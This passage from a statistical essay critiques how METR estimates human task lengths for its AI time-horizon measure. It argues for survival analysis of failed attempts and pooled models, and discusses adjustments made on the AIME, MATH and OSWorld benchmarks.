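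A team that never finds the flag has no such time, so this is a median of successes. On the invented task it would be between 3 and 4 hours, not 6. The clock also measures elapsed time, so a team that opens a challenge, works on three others and sleeps before returning to it will appear slow. This makes the estimated length too long, while leaving out failures makes it too short.

Ranking the failures last would not be a simple fix. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 (49%) solved at least one challenge. If every registered team counts as an attempt, fewer than half solved any given challenge, so no challenge has a median time. But many registered teams presumably never tried most of the challenges. A better denominator would be the number of teams that opened each challenge. Hack The Box should be able to count them, since opening a challenge starts its clock.

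Petrov and Volkov instead varied which top share of teams they counted as experts. Their main graph uses the top 1%, and the horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude for other shares. Using only strong teams probably reduces the number of missing failures, because strong teams solve more of the challenges. But teams reach the top of the leaderboard by solving many challenges, and ties go to the faster team, so this method selects people by their results on the same tasks whose length is being measured. Choosing experts by their record in earlier competitions would avoid this.

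## What does survival analysis do with unfinished attempts?

Ranking the failures last uses the fact that E, F and G did not finish, but not how long they tried. E would rank the same after ten minutes of work as after two and a half hours. Survival analysis uses both facts. It is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, usually a death or the breakdown of a part. Here the event is success, so a baseliner "survives" for as long as they have not completed the task.

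A medical study usually ends with some patients still alive. The researchers know only that these patients survived at least until the study ended, and statisticians call such survival times censored. Similarly, F's and G's completion times are censored at 8 hours, and E's is censored at 2.5 hours. These attempts still carry information. For example, F's attempt shows that F would have needed more than 8 hours to finish.

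Let $T$ be the working time a person would need to complete the task. The survival curve $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the share of people who have not completed it after $t$ hours. It starts at 1 and falls as people finish. The hazard is the rate at which the people who are still working complete the task:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability density of completion times. With a hazard of 0.12 per hour, about 12 in every 1,000 people still working will finish in the next six minutes. Either function is enough to calculate the other, because

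$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

On the invented task, the seven people worked a total of 23.5 hours before the four-hour mark and three finished, which gives a hazard of about 0.13 per hour. After four hours, D, F and G worked another 10 hours in total and only D finished, for a hazard of 0.10 per hour. One completion in the later period is too few to tell whether people who get past four hours are slowing down.

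### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The standard way to estimate a survival curve comes from Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each time somebody completes the task, one takes the share of the people still working who did not complete it, and multiplies these shares together:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

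Here $n_i$ is the number of people still working just before time $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number who complete the task at that time. For the invented task:

| Working time | Still working | Finishes | Share who continue | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 | A | 6/7 | 0.857 |
| 3 hours | 5 | B | 4/5 | 0.686 |
| 4 hours | 4 | C | 3/4 | 0.514 |
| 6 hours | 3 | D | 2/3 | 0.343 |

The number still working drops from seven to five between the first two rows because A finished and E gave up. The curve is flat between completions and ends at 8 hours, when F and G run out of time. The median is 6 hours, the time at which the curve drops from above one half to below it.

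E counts among the people still working at 2 hours and then leaves the calculation, but E's weight stays in it. Each of the seven people starts with a weight of 1/7. When E leaves, the five people who remain divide E's weight equally, so each now has 1/7 + 1/35, or 0.171. The curve falls by this amount at 3, 4 and 6 hours. This amounts to giving E a one in five chance of finishing at each of the times when B, C and D did, and a two in five chance of needing more than eight hours. The result is a compromise between leaving E out and ranking E last.

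The compromise is right only if E's prospects at 2.5 hours were the same as those of the people who carried on. More generally, the method assumes that when people stop is unrelated to how long they would have needed. Giving everyone the same eight-hour budget satisfies this assumption, so F and G are not a problem. Kaplan and Meier warn that in practice the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and people who give up because they are stuck violate it. The recorded times can't be used to detect the violation, because any set of completion and stopping times is compatible with a model in which the two are unrelated.

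Kaplan and Meier also give an example of what happens when a researcher drops the unfinished cases. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 items for one year. Of the first 100, 30 survive the first year and 15 survive both. Of the other 1,000, 250 are still working when their test ends. If the researcher drops those 250, then 15 items out of 850 survive two years, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their own method gives 12.7%, because 280 of the 1,100 items survived the first year and half of the 30 items tested for a second year survived that too. If the items were baseliners and a breakdown were a success, dropping the unfinished attempts would make it look as if almost nobody needed more than two years.

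The method also handles unequal time budgets, which a simple ranking does not. If METR had stopped F after four hours instead of eight, F would count as still working at 2, 3 and 4 hours, then drop out of the calculation. (By convention, when a completion and a stop happen at the same time, the completion is counted first.) The curve would fall to 0.257 at 6 hours instead of 0.343, but the median would still be 6 hours. METR could combine four-hour and eight-hour attempts at the same task, and pay for long attempts only where it needs to know what happens in the later hours.

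With only seven attempts, the curve is very rough. Kaplan and Meier's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.20 for the value at 4 hours, so the true share of people who need more than four hours could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 91%. Removing a single attempt can also change the median. It is 6 hours because the curve at 4 hours is at 0.514, slightly above one half. If E had not taken part, the curve would be exactly at one half from 4 to 6 hours, and the usual convention would put the median at the midpoint, 5 hours.

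### Why the curve gives no average

The mean of a set of positive times equals the area under their survival curve. Up to 8 hours the area consists of five rectangles:

$$2(1) + 1(0.857) + 1(0.686) + 2(0.514) + 2(0.343) \approx 5.26 \text{ hours}$$

This is the restricted mean, an estimate of how long people would work on average if everyone continued until they succeeded or reached eight hours. The plain average of the seven recorded times is lower, at 4.8 hours, because E stopped early.

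The unrestricted mean includes the area under the curve beyond 8 hours, but the curve doesn't extend that far. About 34% of people are still working at that point. If they would all have finished at 10 hours, the mean would be 5.9 hours. If they would all have needed 100 hours, it would be 36.8 hours. The seven attempts give the same Kaplan-Meier curve and the same median in both cases.

For such cases, Kaplan and Meier pass on a suggestion by the statistician Irwin to choose a time limit and report the mean up to that limit. They recommend also reporting the share still surviving at the limit. For the invented task, this would be a restricted mean of 5.3 hours with 34% unfinished at 8 hours. Together these two numbers are a fair summary, but the time-horizon fit uses only one number. The restricted mean alone would be a poor choice because, like the success-only average, it can't exceed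 the time budget.

### Fitting a distribution to successes and failures

To say anything about times beyond the budget, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. One then looks for the parameters that make the seven outcomes most probable. A success contributes the density at its completion time. A censored attempt contributes the probability of needing longer than the time spent:

$$L = \prod_{\text{successes}} f(t_i) \times \prod_{\text{censored}} S(c_j)$$

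For the invented task, the likelihood is $f(2)\,f(3)\,f(4)\,f(6) \times S(2.5)\,S(8)^2$. The $S$ terms don't require guessing when E, F and G would have finished. They only penalise parameters under which almost everyone finishes quickly. This method makes the same assumption about stopping as the Kaplan-Meier curve.

The exponential distribution is the simplest choice. Its hazard is a constant $\lambda$, so $f(t) = \lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ and $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. The seven people worked 33.5 hours in total and four succeeded, so the likelihood becomes

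$$L = \lambda^4 e^{-33.5\,\lambda}$$

This is largest at $\lambda = 4/33.5$, or 0.12 per hour. The mean is $1/\lambda$, the total time divided by the number of successes, or 8.4 hours. The median is the mean times $\log 2$, or 5.8 hours. A constant hazard is hard to believe for a real task, because it implies that a person is as likely to finish in the first minute, before reading the instructions, as in any later minute that they are still working.

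No formula gives the best-fitting log-normal distribution, but a computer quickly finds it. It has a median of 5.5 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.70 in the logged times. The logged times of the four successes alone have a standard deviation of only 0.46. The censored attempts increase the estimated spread because the times for F and G must be above 8 hours. The log-normal correction described earlier gave 5.9 hours, but it used a spread of 0.78 taken from other tasks and counted E as if E had worked to the end of the budget.

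A third option is the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts. Its survival curve is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-(t/a)^k\right)$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. When $k = 1$ it reduces to the exponential. When $k$ is above 1 the hazard rises with time. The best fit has $k = 1.72$ and $a = 7.18$ hours, and its median is 5.8 hours.

The three distributions give almost the same median but disagree about slow people:

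| | Exponential | Log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Mean | 8.4 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Share unfinished after 16 hours | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Typical total time for F and G | 13.8 hours | 11.4 hours | 10.4 hours |

The last two rows follow from the hazards. Under the exponential, someone who has worked for eight hours has the same expected time remaining as when they started. Under the Weibull fit, their hazard is 0.26 per hour at 8 hours and 0.43 at 16 hours, so the longer they have worked, the more likely they are to finish in the next hour. The log-normal hazard rises to a peak of 0.21 per hour shortly before the seventh hour and then declines, which suits a task where people still working late tend to be stuck.

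The seven outcomes give only weak evidence for one distribution over another. They are about 1.6 times as probable under the best-fitting log-normal as under the best-fitting Weibull, and about 3.3 times as probable as under the best-fitting exponential, which has one fewer parameter. Finding the right shape requires data from many tasks. The choice hardly matters for this task's median, because the 95% confidence interval under the log-normal runs from about 3 to 10 hours, far wider than the gap between the estimates of 5.5 and 5.8 hours.

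### When most attempts are unfinished

The medians agree because four of the seven people finished, so the data reach roughly to the middle of the distribution. With a budget of 3.5 hours, only A and B would have succeeded. E would still have quit at 2.5 hours, and C, D, F and G would all have run out of time. The Kaplan-Meier curve would stop at 0.686 and have no median. The fitted distributions would still supply one:

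| Time budget | Exponential | Log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.1 hours |

All the medians in the bottom row are longer than the longest time anyone worked. The exponential fit depends only on the totals, two successes in 21.5 hours of work. The other two fits also depend on when the successes occurred, and both came between the second and third hour. Because these times are so close together, the fits imply that people's times vary little and that the rest would have finished soon. This is wrong for D, who needed six hours, but nobody would have known that from data collected under the shorter budget.

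One might hope that more baseliners would solve the problem. They would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't reveal anything about times beyond the budget. Take a hard task on which METR has tested thousands of people for eight hours each, and 5% finished within four hours and 20% within eight. A log-normal and a Weibull distribution can both match these two shares exactly, and they also nearly agree in between: the share who finish within six hours is 12.0% under one and 11.4% under the other. Beyond eight hours they go separate ways:

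| | Log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16.5 hours | 13.7 hours |
| Mean | 24.0 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Time by which 90% finish | 50 hours | 24 hours |

Giving a few people more time would do more to settle the question than adding thousands of eight-hour attempts. Of the three quantities, the median is least affected by a wrong choice of distribution, because it is closest to the observed times. Even so, the two medians differ by a fifth, and the gap would widen on harder tasks, which matter most for the newest AI systems.

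A fitted distribution also gives every task a finite median, even when some people could never do the task. If 60% of people would never finish, there is no true median, and a Kaplan-Meier curve from long enough attempts would level off at 0.6. A log-normal or Weibull curve must eventually fall to zero, so its median would be large but finite.

### Rats with a time limit

Researchers who study animal behaviour have faced the same problem for decades. In the Morris water maze, a test of memory, a rat or mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. The experimenter takes it out after a fixed time, commonly 60 seconds for mice and 90 seconds for rats, so that it does not drown from exhaustion. An animal that has not found the platform by then is in the same position as F and G. In the rodent data behind *Analysis of Morris Water Maze data with Bayesian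 statistical methods*, the most common time was the 60-second cut-off.

Budaev (1997) complained that most researchers in the field either gave animals that didn't finish an arbitrary score or ignored them. METR's rule also leaves out unfinished attempts. In *Statistical analysis of latency outcomes in behavioral experiments*, Jahn-Eimermacher, Lasarzik and Raber (2011) objected to the usual analysis of variance, which compares the average times of groups of animals. This method can't properly handle an animal that never finishes, and they warned that the results may be biased and misleading. They proposed survival analysis instead, partly because it requires weaker assumptions about the distribution of times.

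For example, a recent mouse experiment that followed their advice, *Neurobehavioral Consequences of the 5′-AMP-Induced Torpor-like Hypothermic State*, measured the time until a mouse first reared up on its hind legs. The median was 86 seconds for the control mice, and 202 and 256 seconds for two groups that had spent time in the cold. Mice in these two groups began to rear at rates 77% and 82% lower than in the control group. The comparison of rates uses every mouse, including any that never reared while the experimenters were watching.

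Others prefer to assume that the times follow a particular distribution. In *Accelerated Failure Time Survival Model to Analyze Morris Water Maze Latency Data*, Andersen, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied maze times after brain injury, combining data on 46 uninjured and 61 injured rats from three studies. The description of their data, *Moody Project Survival Analysis Morris Water Maze Dataset*, recommends accelerated failure time models, in which a variable such as injury multiplies the time an animal needs. These models can use a log-normal or Weibull distribution. They would also suit baseliners, since one could estimate the factor by which experience shortens their times.

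The most useful test here used simulated rats, because in a simulation we can know how long each unfinished trial would have taken. Young and Hoane (2021), in *Mixed effects modeling of Morris water maze data revisited*, simulated five groups of ten rats that learned the maze over ten days with a 90-second cut-off. Three groups needed an average of 100 seconds on the first day, so many of their times were censored. For these groups, two ordinary regressions that recorded each unfinished trial as 90 seconds gave first-day estimates that were too short. Censored regressions, which use the likelihood described above, gave estimates that were too long. Their error was larger with a gamma distribution, another skewed shape, than with a Weibull, and it shrank when Young and Hoane simulated 100 rats per group.

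In Young and Hoane's experience, the choice among log-normal, gamma and Weibull makes little difference when about 10% or fewer of the times are censored. Between 38% and 49% of the attempts on METR's longer tasks did not succeed. If most of those failures count as censored, METR's share is well above 10%, and the choice may matter. Young and Hoane also got overestimates with small groups, so a correction for missing failures can overshoot. This is a concern for METR, which has only about seven attempts per task.

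In a second simulation, Young and Hoane created two groups that learned at the same rate, but one was slower overall and so was cut off at 90 seconds more often. Regressions that ignored the censoring wrongly showed the groups learning at different rates. When the groups did learn at different rates, an ordinary Weibull regression showed only half the true difference. The censored regression gave the right result both times. METR defends its time horizons partly by arguing that errors in the level of task lengths matter little for the doubling time. The simulation shows that a cut-off that affects slow cases more than fast ones can also distort a rate of change, though METR drops failures instead of recording them at the cut-off, and its tasks span a far wider range of times.

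### METR's reason for not using it

In its January 2026 note, METR accepts that survival analysis, which would treat a failure after X hours as "more than X hours", would increase its estimates of task length. METR repeats its principled reason for excluding failures, which is that baseliners "often failed for non-relevant reasons".

This reason is weaker against survival analysis than against a method that counts every failure as proof of difficulty. Censoring was invented for observations that end for irrelevant reasons. One example in Kaplan and Meier is a vacuum tube test that ends because somebody needs the equipment for another purpose. Similarly, if a family emergency ends a baseliner's attempt after three hours, the calculation uses only the fact that the person would have needed more than three hours. If the emergency happened after five minutes, the attempt would hardly affect the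 result.

The objection is stronger when the baseliner lacked the expertise for the task. The fact that such a person needed more than three hours doesn't show how long a qualified person would take, which is what METR wants to measure. METR should remove these attempts before the analysis, along with any successes by equally unqualified people. Attempts that ended in boredom or a wrong answer are harder to classify, because both may be more common among people who would have needed longer. METR could use its recordings to sort at least some failures by cause, then apply survival analysis to the attempts that remain.

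METR's note gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends heavily on how long people worked before they failed. On the invented task, the success-only average is 3.46 hours. If E, F and G had all stopped within a few minutes, the log-normal median would be almost the same. If they had all stopped after 2.5 hours, it would be 3.7 hours. With their actual times, it is 5.5 hours. Leaving out E as irrelevant only reduces it to 5.3 hours, because F and G account for nearly all of the increase.

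## What is gained by estimating all tasks together?

With seven attempts, the median time for the invented task could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 hours, and most real tasks have fewer attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 typically have about four attempts each. For 29% of those tasks, the length is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time. Some attempts also fail, and Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, says that an HCAST task's length is usually based on two or three successes.

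Suppose three people attempt a task and all succeed. If the natural logarithms of their times have a standard deviation of 0.78, the standard error of the average is $0.78/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.45$. Since $e^{0.45} \approx 1.6$, a typical error makes the estimated task length too high or too low by a factor of 1.6. The 95% interval covers a factor of 2.4 in each direction. With a single attempt, the typical error is a factor of 2.2 and the interval covers a factor of 4.6 in each direction.

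Three recorded times contain too little information for any average to remove this noise, but the rest of the data may help. Other tasks show how much people's times usually vary, and the same people's other attempts show who tends to be slow.

### How noisy are attempts and estimates?

The 0.78 figure comes from Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions. He treated each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by log-normal noise, with the same spread on every task, and estimated that spread from tasks with more than one success. METR reports his estimate that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. The model fitted reasonably well, and he found no clear sign that some tasks were noisier than others.

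Barry measured the noise in researchers' estimates using tasks whose length a researcher had guessed before baseliners completed them. The standard deviation was 1.05 in logged time, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of about four of the true length. Since information is proportional to the inverse square of the standard deviation, one successful attempt provides about as much information as 1.8 independent estimates. In an earlier comment on Moss's post, Barry had passed on a worse figure from memory, that only 60% of estimates came within a factor of three, which would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3.

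Both measurements come from tasks that people can finish, but most of the tasks that depend on estimates are ones that people can't. Barry wrote in the same comments that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had baseline times. Nobody knows whether researchers guess as well on a 20-hour task as on a two-hour one. The 0.78 is probably also too low, since it comes only from successful attempts.

### One model for every attempt

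A pooled model describes all attempts at all tasks with one equation:

$$\log T_{ij} = b_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$T_{ij}$ is the time that person $i$ would need to complete task $j$. The task's length is $\exp(b_j)$, the median time across qualified people. The term $u_i$ is positive for someone who tends to be slow and negative for someone fast, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a lucky first guess or a bad morning. Each of the three has its own bell curve:

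$$b_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \omega^2), \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The fit estimates the centre $\mu$ and the three spreads along with the individual tasks and people. Successes and unfinished attempts enter just as in survival analysis for a single task, so an attempt that stopped after $c$ hours contributes the probability of lasting longer:

$$P(T_{ij} > c) = \Phi\left(\frac{b_j + u_i - \log c}{\sigma}\right)$$

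The simplest gain is a shared estimate of the spread. One success is not enough to estimate a task's spread, but the model can use the spread from other tasks to calculate how likely a time-out is. This makes little difference on the invented task. The best-fitting median is 5.6 hours if other tasks set the spread at 0.78, compared with 5.5 hours if the spread is estimated from the task's own seven attempts.

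Knowing how fast a person usually works changes how much their failure counts. Suppose F usually takes twice as long as others on the same tasks. F's time-out at eight hours then shows only that a typical person would probably need more than about four. The median of the invented task drops from 5.6 to 5.2 hours. METR would not have to decide whether F was "qualified", at least if F is slow in general and doesn't just lack knowledge that matters only on this task.

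### How far does one task move towards the others?

When a task has few attempts, the model doesn't fully believe them. It pulls the estimate towards the length it would have expected without them, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. For a task with $n$ successes and no failures, and ignoring differences between people,

$$\hat b_j = w\,\bar y_j + (1 - w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

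where $\bar y_j$ is the average of the logged times. The weight $w$ on the task's own attempts rises towards 1 as attempts accumulate.

The overall average is a poor guide to any one task when lengths vary so widely. A researcher's estimate is a better one, so one can replace $\mu$ with the log of that estimate and set $\tau$ to 1.05. Suppose a researcher guesses 12 hours, and the people who then try the task average 2 hours:

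| Successes averaging 2 hours | Weight on the attempts | Combined length | Typical error, attempts alone | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 hours | none available | factor of 2.86 |
| 1 | 64% | 3.8 hours | factor of 2.18 | factor of 1.87 |
| 3 | 84% | 2.6 hours | factor of 1.57 | factor of 1.51 |
| 7 | 93% | 2.3 hours | factor of 1.34 | factor of 1.33 |

Pooling mainly helps tasks with one success or none. It adds little precision for tasks with three or more successes, and for those tasks METR would do better to pay for a fourth attempt than to build a complicated model.

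If a researcher estimates that a task takes 6 hours, and three people each work on it for 8 hours without finishing, there is no success-only average or Kaplan-Meier median. The pooled model starts from 6 hours and raises the estimate to about 20 hours, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 90 hours, because three time-outs would be unlikely for a 6-hour task. If an emergency had stopped all three people after one hour, the estimate would rise only to 7.5 hours.

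abstractapplic's own task was a real case of this kind, since no baseliner ever completed it. METR's estimate rested mainly on the hours that one tester reported, apart from the lower bound that the failures provided. A pooled model would combine the two by a fixed rule and attach an interval that shows how little anyone knows.

The model also accounts for two opposing errors on long tasks. Dropping failures makes the estimated lengths too short, while noise makes the longest ones too long. For example, suppose a task has one success at 7 hours, in a suite whose typical length is one hour with a standard deviation of 1.7 in log length. Shrinkage alone lowers the estimate to 5 hours, but if two other people ran out of time at 8 hours, the estimate is about 11 hours. Whether the model's estimate for a given long task is longer or shorter than METR's would depend on the task's failures, and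 the same fit could show which is true for the suite as a whole.

### What each layer assumes

Using a common spread assumes that all tasks are equally unpredictable, which is probably false. If a task depends on one trick that people either see at once or miss for days, a time-out is weaker evidence of a long median than the shared spread implies, and the estimate is too high.

The term for people assumes that someone who is slow on one task is slow on all of them, in the same proportion. It also works only if the sets of tasks that different people attempt overlap. If security specialists attempted only security tasks and machine learning engineers only machine learning tasks, there would be no way to tell whether the security tasks were longer or the security specialists slower. METR's baseliners made about four attempts each, so their estimated speeds would be uncertain, and the model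 would pull those estimates towards the average too.

The distribution of task lengths matters most when a task has no successful attempts. The estimate of 20 hours above depends on researchers' guesses being as noisy as Barry found. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.05, the same three time-outs would give about 11 hours. The estimate also assumes that unfinished tasks resemble finished ones for which researchers made the same guess. This assumption fails if researchers systematically underestimate the tasks that nobody can do, for example because they overlook the same obstacle.

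Like the single-task methods, pooling gives wrong estimates if people quit when they are stuck, unless their general speed explains the quitting. The same error recurs across tasks, so a larger dataset only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

### The shape of real completion times

Seven attempts at a task are hardly enough to distinguish a log-normal distribution of completion times from a Weibull. Pooling the tasks makes this possible, because one can subtract each task's average log time from its individual log times and examine the residuals from all tasks together.

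A data science student did this in a reply to Moss's post, using attempts that METR has published. The student compared three shapes by how well each predicts an attempt from all the others. The score adds up the log of the probability density that the model gives to each held-out attempt, so a less negative number is better:

| Distribution of times | Predictive score |
|---|---|
| Student-t (on the log scale) | −1097.5 |
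| Log-normal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull | −1219.3 |

Student's t is a bell curve with thicker tails, so it allows for more people who are far faster or far slower than usual. The Weibull, which Moss had suggested trying, does worst because on a log scale Weibull times always have their longer tail on the fast side, while the real times have theirs on the slow side.

The gaps look large. If there were about 300 attempts, a difference of 67 points would mean that the Student-t makes a typical held-out attempt about 25% more probable than the log-normal does. But a handful of extreme attempts could produce much of the gap. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* describes the usual practice of reporting such a difference with its standard error, which the student's comment doesn't include.

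The comment doesn't mention failed attempts either. If the student used only completed ones, the budget had already excluded some of the slowest people, so the real slow tail is probably even longer.

With thicker tails, a time-out on a task that others finish in an hour would be weaker evidence that the task is long, because very slow attempts would be more common. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom has fairly thick tails. Scaled so that 80% of people still fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median, it raises the share who need more than eight hours for a one-hour task from 1 in 260 to 1 in 60. Even 1 in 60 is far too few to explain the failure rate of about one half on real one-hour tasks.

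### Models that pool the AI results

Several researchers have pooled METR's tasks, but they pooled the results of the AI systems and left the human times alone.

Moss used a Bayesian model from item response theory, in which each AI system has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a parameter for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. A task's difficulty depends on the log of the time it takes humans, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than expected for its length is as difficult for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

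Moss had only one average human time per task, not the individual attempts, and he treated those averages as the true times. He warns that this makes all his intervals too narrow. He suggests treating the true times as unknown and using the baselines to help estimate them, and he expects that some of the apparent variation in difficulty would then turn out to be noise in the human times. But he also thinks that with only one average per task, the result would depend mostly on the starting assumptions.

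Barry replied that he had built his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model, as yet unpublished. He separated tasks with baselines from tasks with only estimates, and used only the first group to calculate time horizons. Moss had given both groups the same random term, so the noise in the estimates made tasks look more variable than they are. Barry thinks this probably explains why Moss's 80% horizons are so much shorter than his own.

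Nguyen and Fithian model AI performance in more detail. Their model lets difficulty vary nonlinearly with human time and gives each of the 79 task families a shared effect, so that results on one task inform the estimates for others in its family. They take the human times as given and say that they assume these are well measured.

Researchers can also infer human times from AI results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated task difficulty from the successes and failures of AI models on several benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They used this relationship to assign human times to tasks on other benchmarks without timing anyone on them.

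Estimating all tasks together could fill in lengths for tasks that no baseliner completed, but I don't expect those estimates to be very precise, judging by Moss's spread of 4.7. Even knowing exactly how hard a task is for AI would give only about a quarter as much information about its length as one successful human attempt, or somewhat more if part of the spread is noise in the human times. The approach also fails on the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues restricted their analysis of the security benchmark Cybench to tasks that at least one model had solved, because difficulty estimates for the others are unreliable. Since METR's lengths set the scale, any bias from dropping failures also carries over to every benchmark.

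Estimating all tasks together can also be circular, because the AI results affect the task lengths used to measure AI. Suppose the one person who finishes a task takes 7 hours, and every AI system solves it easily. A joint model would attribute the 7 hours partly to an unusually slow person and lower the task's estimated length. That would be a mistake if the task really takes people 7 hours and happens to suit AI, which a time horizon should reflect. Fitting the human attempts first, and using only the resulting lengths in the AI analysis, avoids this.

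The time-horizon fit should account for uncertainty in the task lengths. One can draw a plausible length for every task, fit the time horizon, and repeat this many times, which answers ErnestScribbler's objection that METR treats each length as exact. Lengths that have been shrunk should not be corrected for noise again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) studies how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task. It distinguishes recorded times that scatter around the true length from true lengths that scatter around the recorded value. Plain averages have the first kind of error, and shrunken lengths have roughly the second. METR's noise correction adds artificial noise, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. In Zhao's setting, it overcorrects when the error is of the second kind.

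Zhao also points out that, without strong assumptions, AI results and recorded times aren't enough to estimate how large the error in those times is. That estimate requires repeated human attempts. Barry used only the successful attempts for this, and none of the later models includes the failures either.

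## How much human effort does one success take?

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on benchmarks outside its own suite. For three of them, it measured task length by dividing the human time for a task by the share of people who succeed. METR describes the result as the expected total human time spent if one picks people at random until somebody succeeds.

For the invented task, this expected effort is 8.4 hours, more than twice the success-only average of 3.46 hours.

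### From attempts to expected effort

Suppose each new person succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened to the people before them. Let $\bar t$ be the average time of an attempt, counting successes and failures alike. An employer who hires people until one succeeds always pays for one attempt. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and they face the same expected cost $E$ all over again:

$$E = \bar t + (1-p)\,E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{\bar t}{p}$$

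Another way to get there is to count the failures. On average, $(1-p)/p$ of them come before the first success. If successes take $\bar t_s$ hours on average and failures take $\bar t_f$, then

$$E = \bar t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar t_f = \frac{p\,\bar t_s + (1-p)\,\bar t_f}{p} = \frac{\bar t}{p}$$

On the invented task, successes average 3.75 hours, failures average 6.17 hours, and there are 0.75 failures per success, so $E = 3.75 + 0.75 \times 6.17 \approx 8.4$ hours. Dividing the total time by the number of successes gives the same result more quickly, $33.5/4 \approx 8.4$. The averages have to be arithmetic means because the employer pays for the total hours.

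Dividing the average time of the successes by the success rate gives $3.75/(4/7) \approx 6.6$ hours. This is too low because it counts each failure as 3.75 hours instead of 6.17. If people had failed by submitting quick guesses, the estimate would be too high.

Psychologists use the same shortcut to combine speed and accuracy in one number, the inverse efficiency score. In an example from *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, someone who averages 900 milliseconds on correct answers and gets 90% right has a score of 1,000 milliseconds. Most studies use only the correct responses, although the score's inventors suggested using all of them, according to *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency*. If the errors in this example took 1,200 milliseconds each, including that time would raise the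 score by only 3%. On the invented task, where three of seven people fail and two of those three work for eight hours, including the time spent on failed attempts raises the result by 28%.

### What METR did with it

METR's stated definition requires the average time over all attempts, but its data did not always include that average. One example is OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. METR estimated the human times by dividing the lengths of demonstrations by 0.7236, because people succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks. If the demonstrations show only successful attempts, as seems likely, METR used the shortcut of dividing successful times by the success rate.

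Dividing by 0.7236 makes every OSWorld task 38% longer, including tasks that everyone completes. It therefore raises every AI system's horizon on OSWorld by 38% and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

The adjustment matters far more for the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination), which gives contestants 180 minutes for 15 questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that success rates fall from 0.98 on the first question to 0.10 on the last. If the times are evenly spaced on a log scale, the first question takes 4.8 minutes and the last takes 24. Dividing by the success rates raises these to 4.9 and 238 minutes, so the last question takes longer than the whole exam and 49 times as long as the first, instead of five times. An AI system that progressed from the first question to the last would double its horizon 5.6 times instead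 of 2.3, and most of that apparent growth would come from the assumed success rates.

Those rates describe someone who gets about 10 questions right, roughly a top-250 score in the United States. METR chose this level to be roughly consistent with its other baselines, and notes that task lengths would be shorter if based on top scorers. If a stronger contestant had a 50% chance of solving the last question, that question's length would be 48 minutes instead of 238.

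For MATH, a set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself without a calculator. He got 24 of 28 problems right and divided the times at each of five difficulty levels by his success rate at that level. Each level had only five or six problems, so one more mistake can change the adjusted times a lot. Getting three of five right instead of four, for example, would raise the adjustment from a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. The data also come from only one person, so the result doesn't measure how much effort one success would take if people were drawn at random.

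METR did not adjust its own suite, where it considers many failures irrelevant to AI, so its horizons there may be too low by comparison. If all the failures counted, even the shortcut would lengthen METR's longer tasks by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on average, because 51% to 62% of attempts at them succeeded.

A factor of two would not change METR's finding that horizons on computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning. But it matters when comparing the software, mathematics and science benchmarks, whose horizons mostly lay between 50 and 200 minutes. The task lengths for METR's suite, GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems) all lack the adjustment.

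### Why the exponential fit gives the same number

The exponential distribution fitted to the seven attempts also had a mean of 8.4 hours, because its mean is the total time divided by the number of successes. The two methods therefore agree on any set of attempts with at least one success.

The agreement comes from the constant hazard. Replacing someone who has worked for eight hours with a newcomer neither saves nor wastes time, so using a series of people takes the same total effort as letting one person continue.

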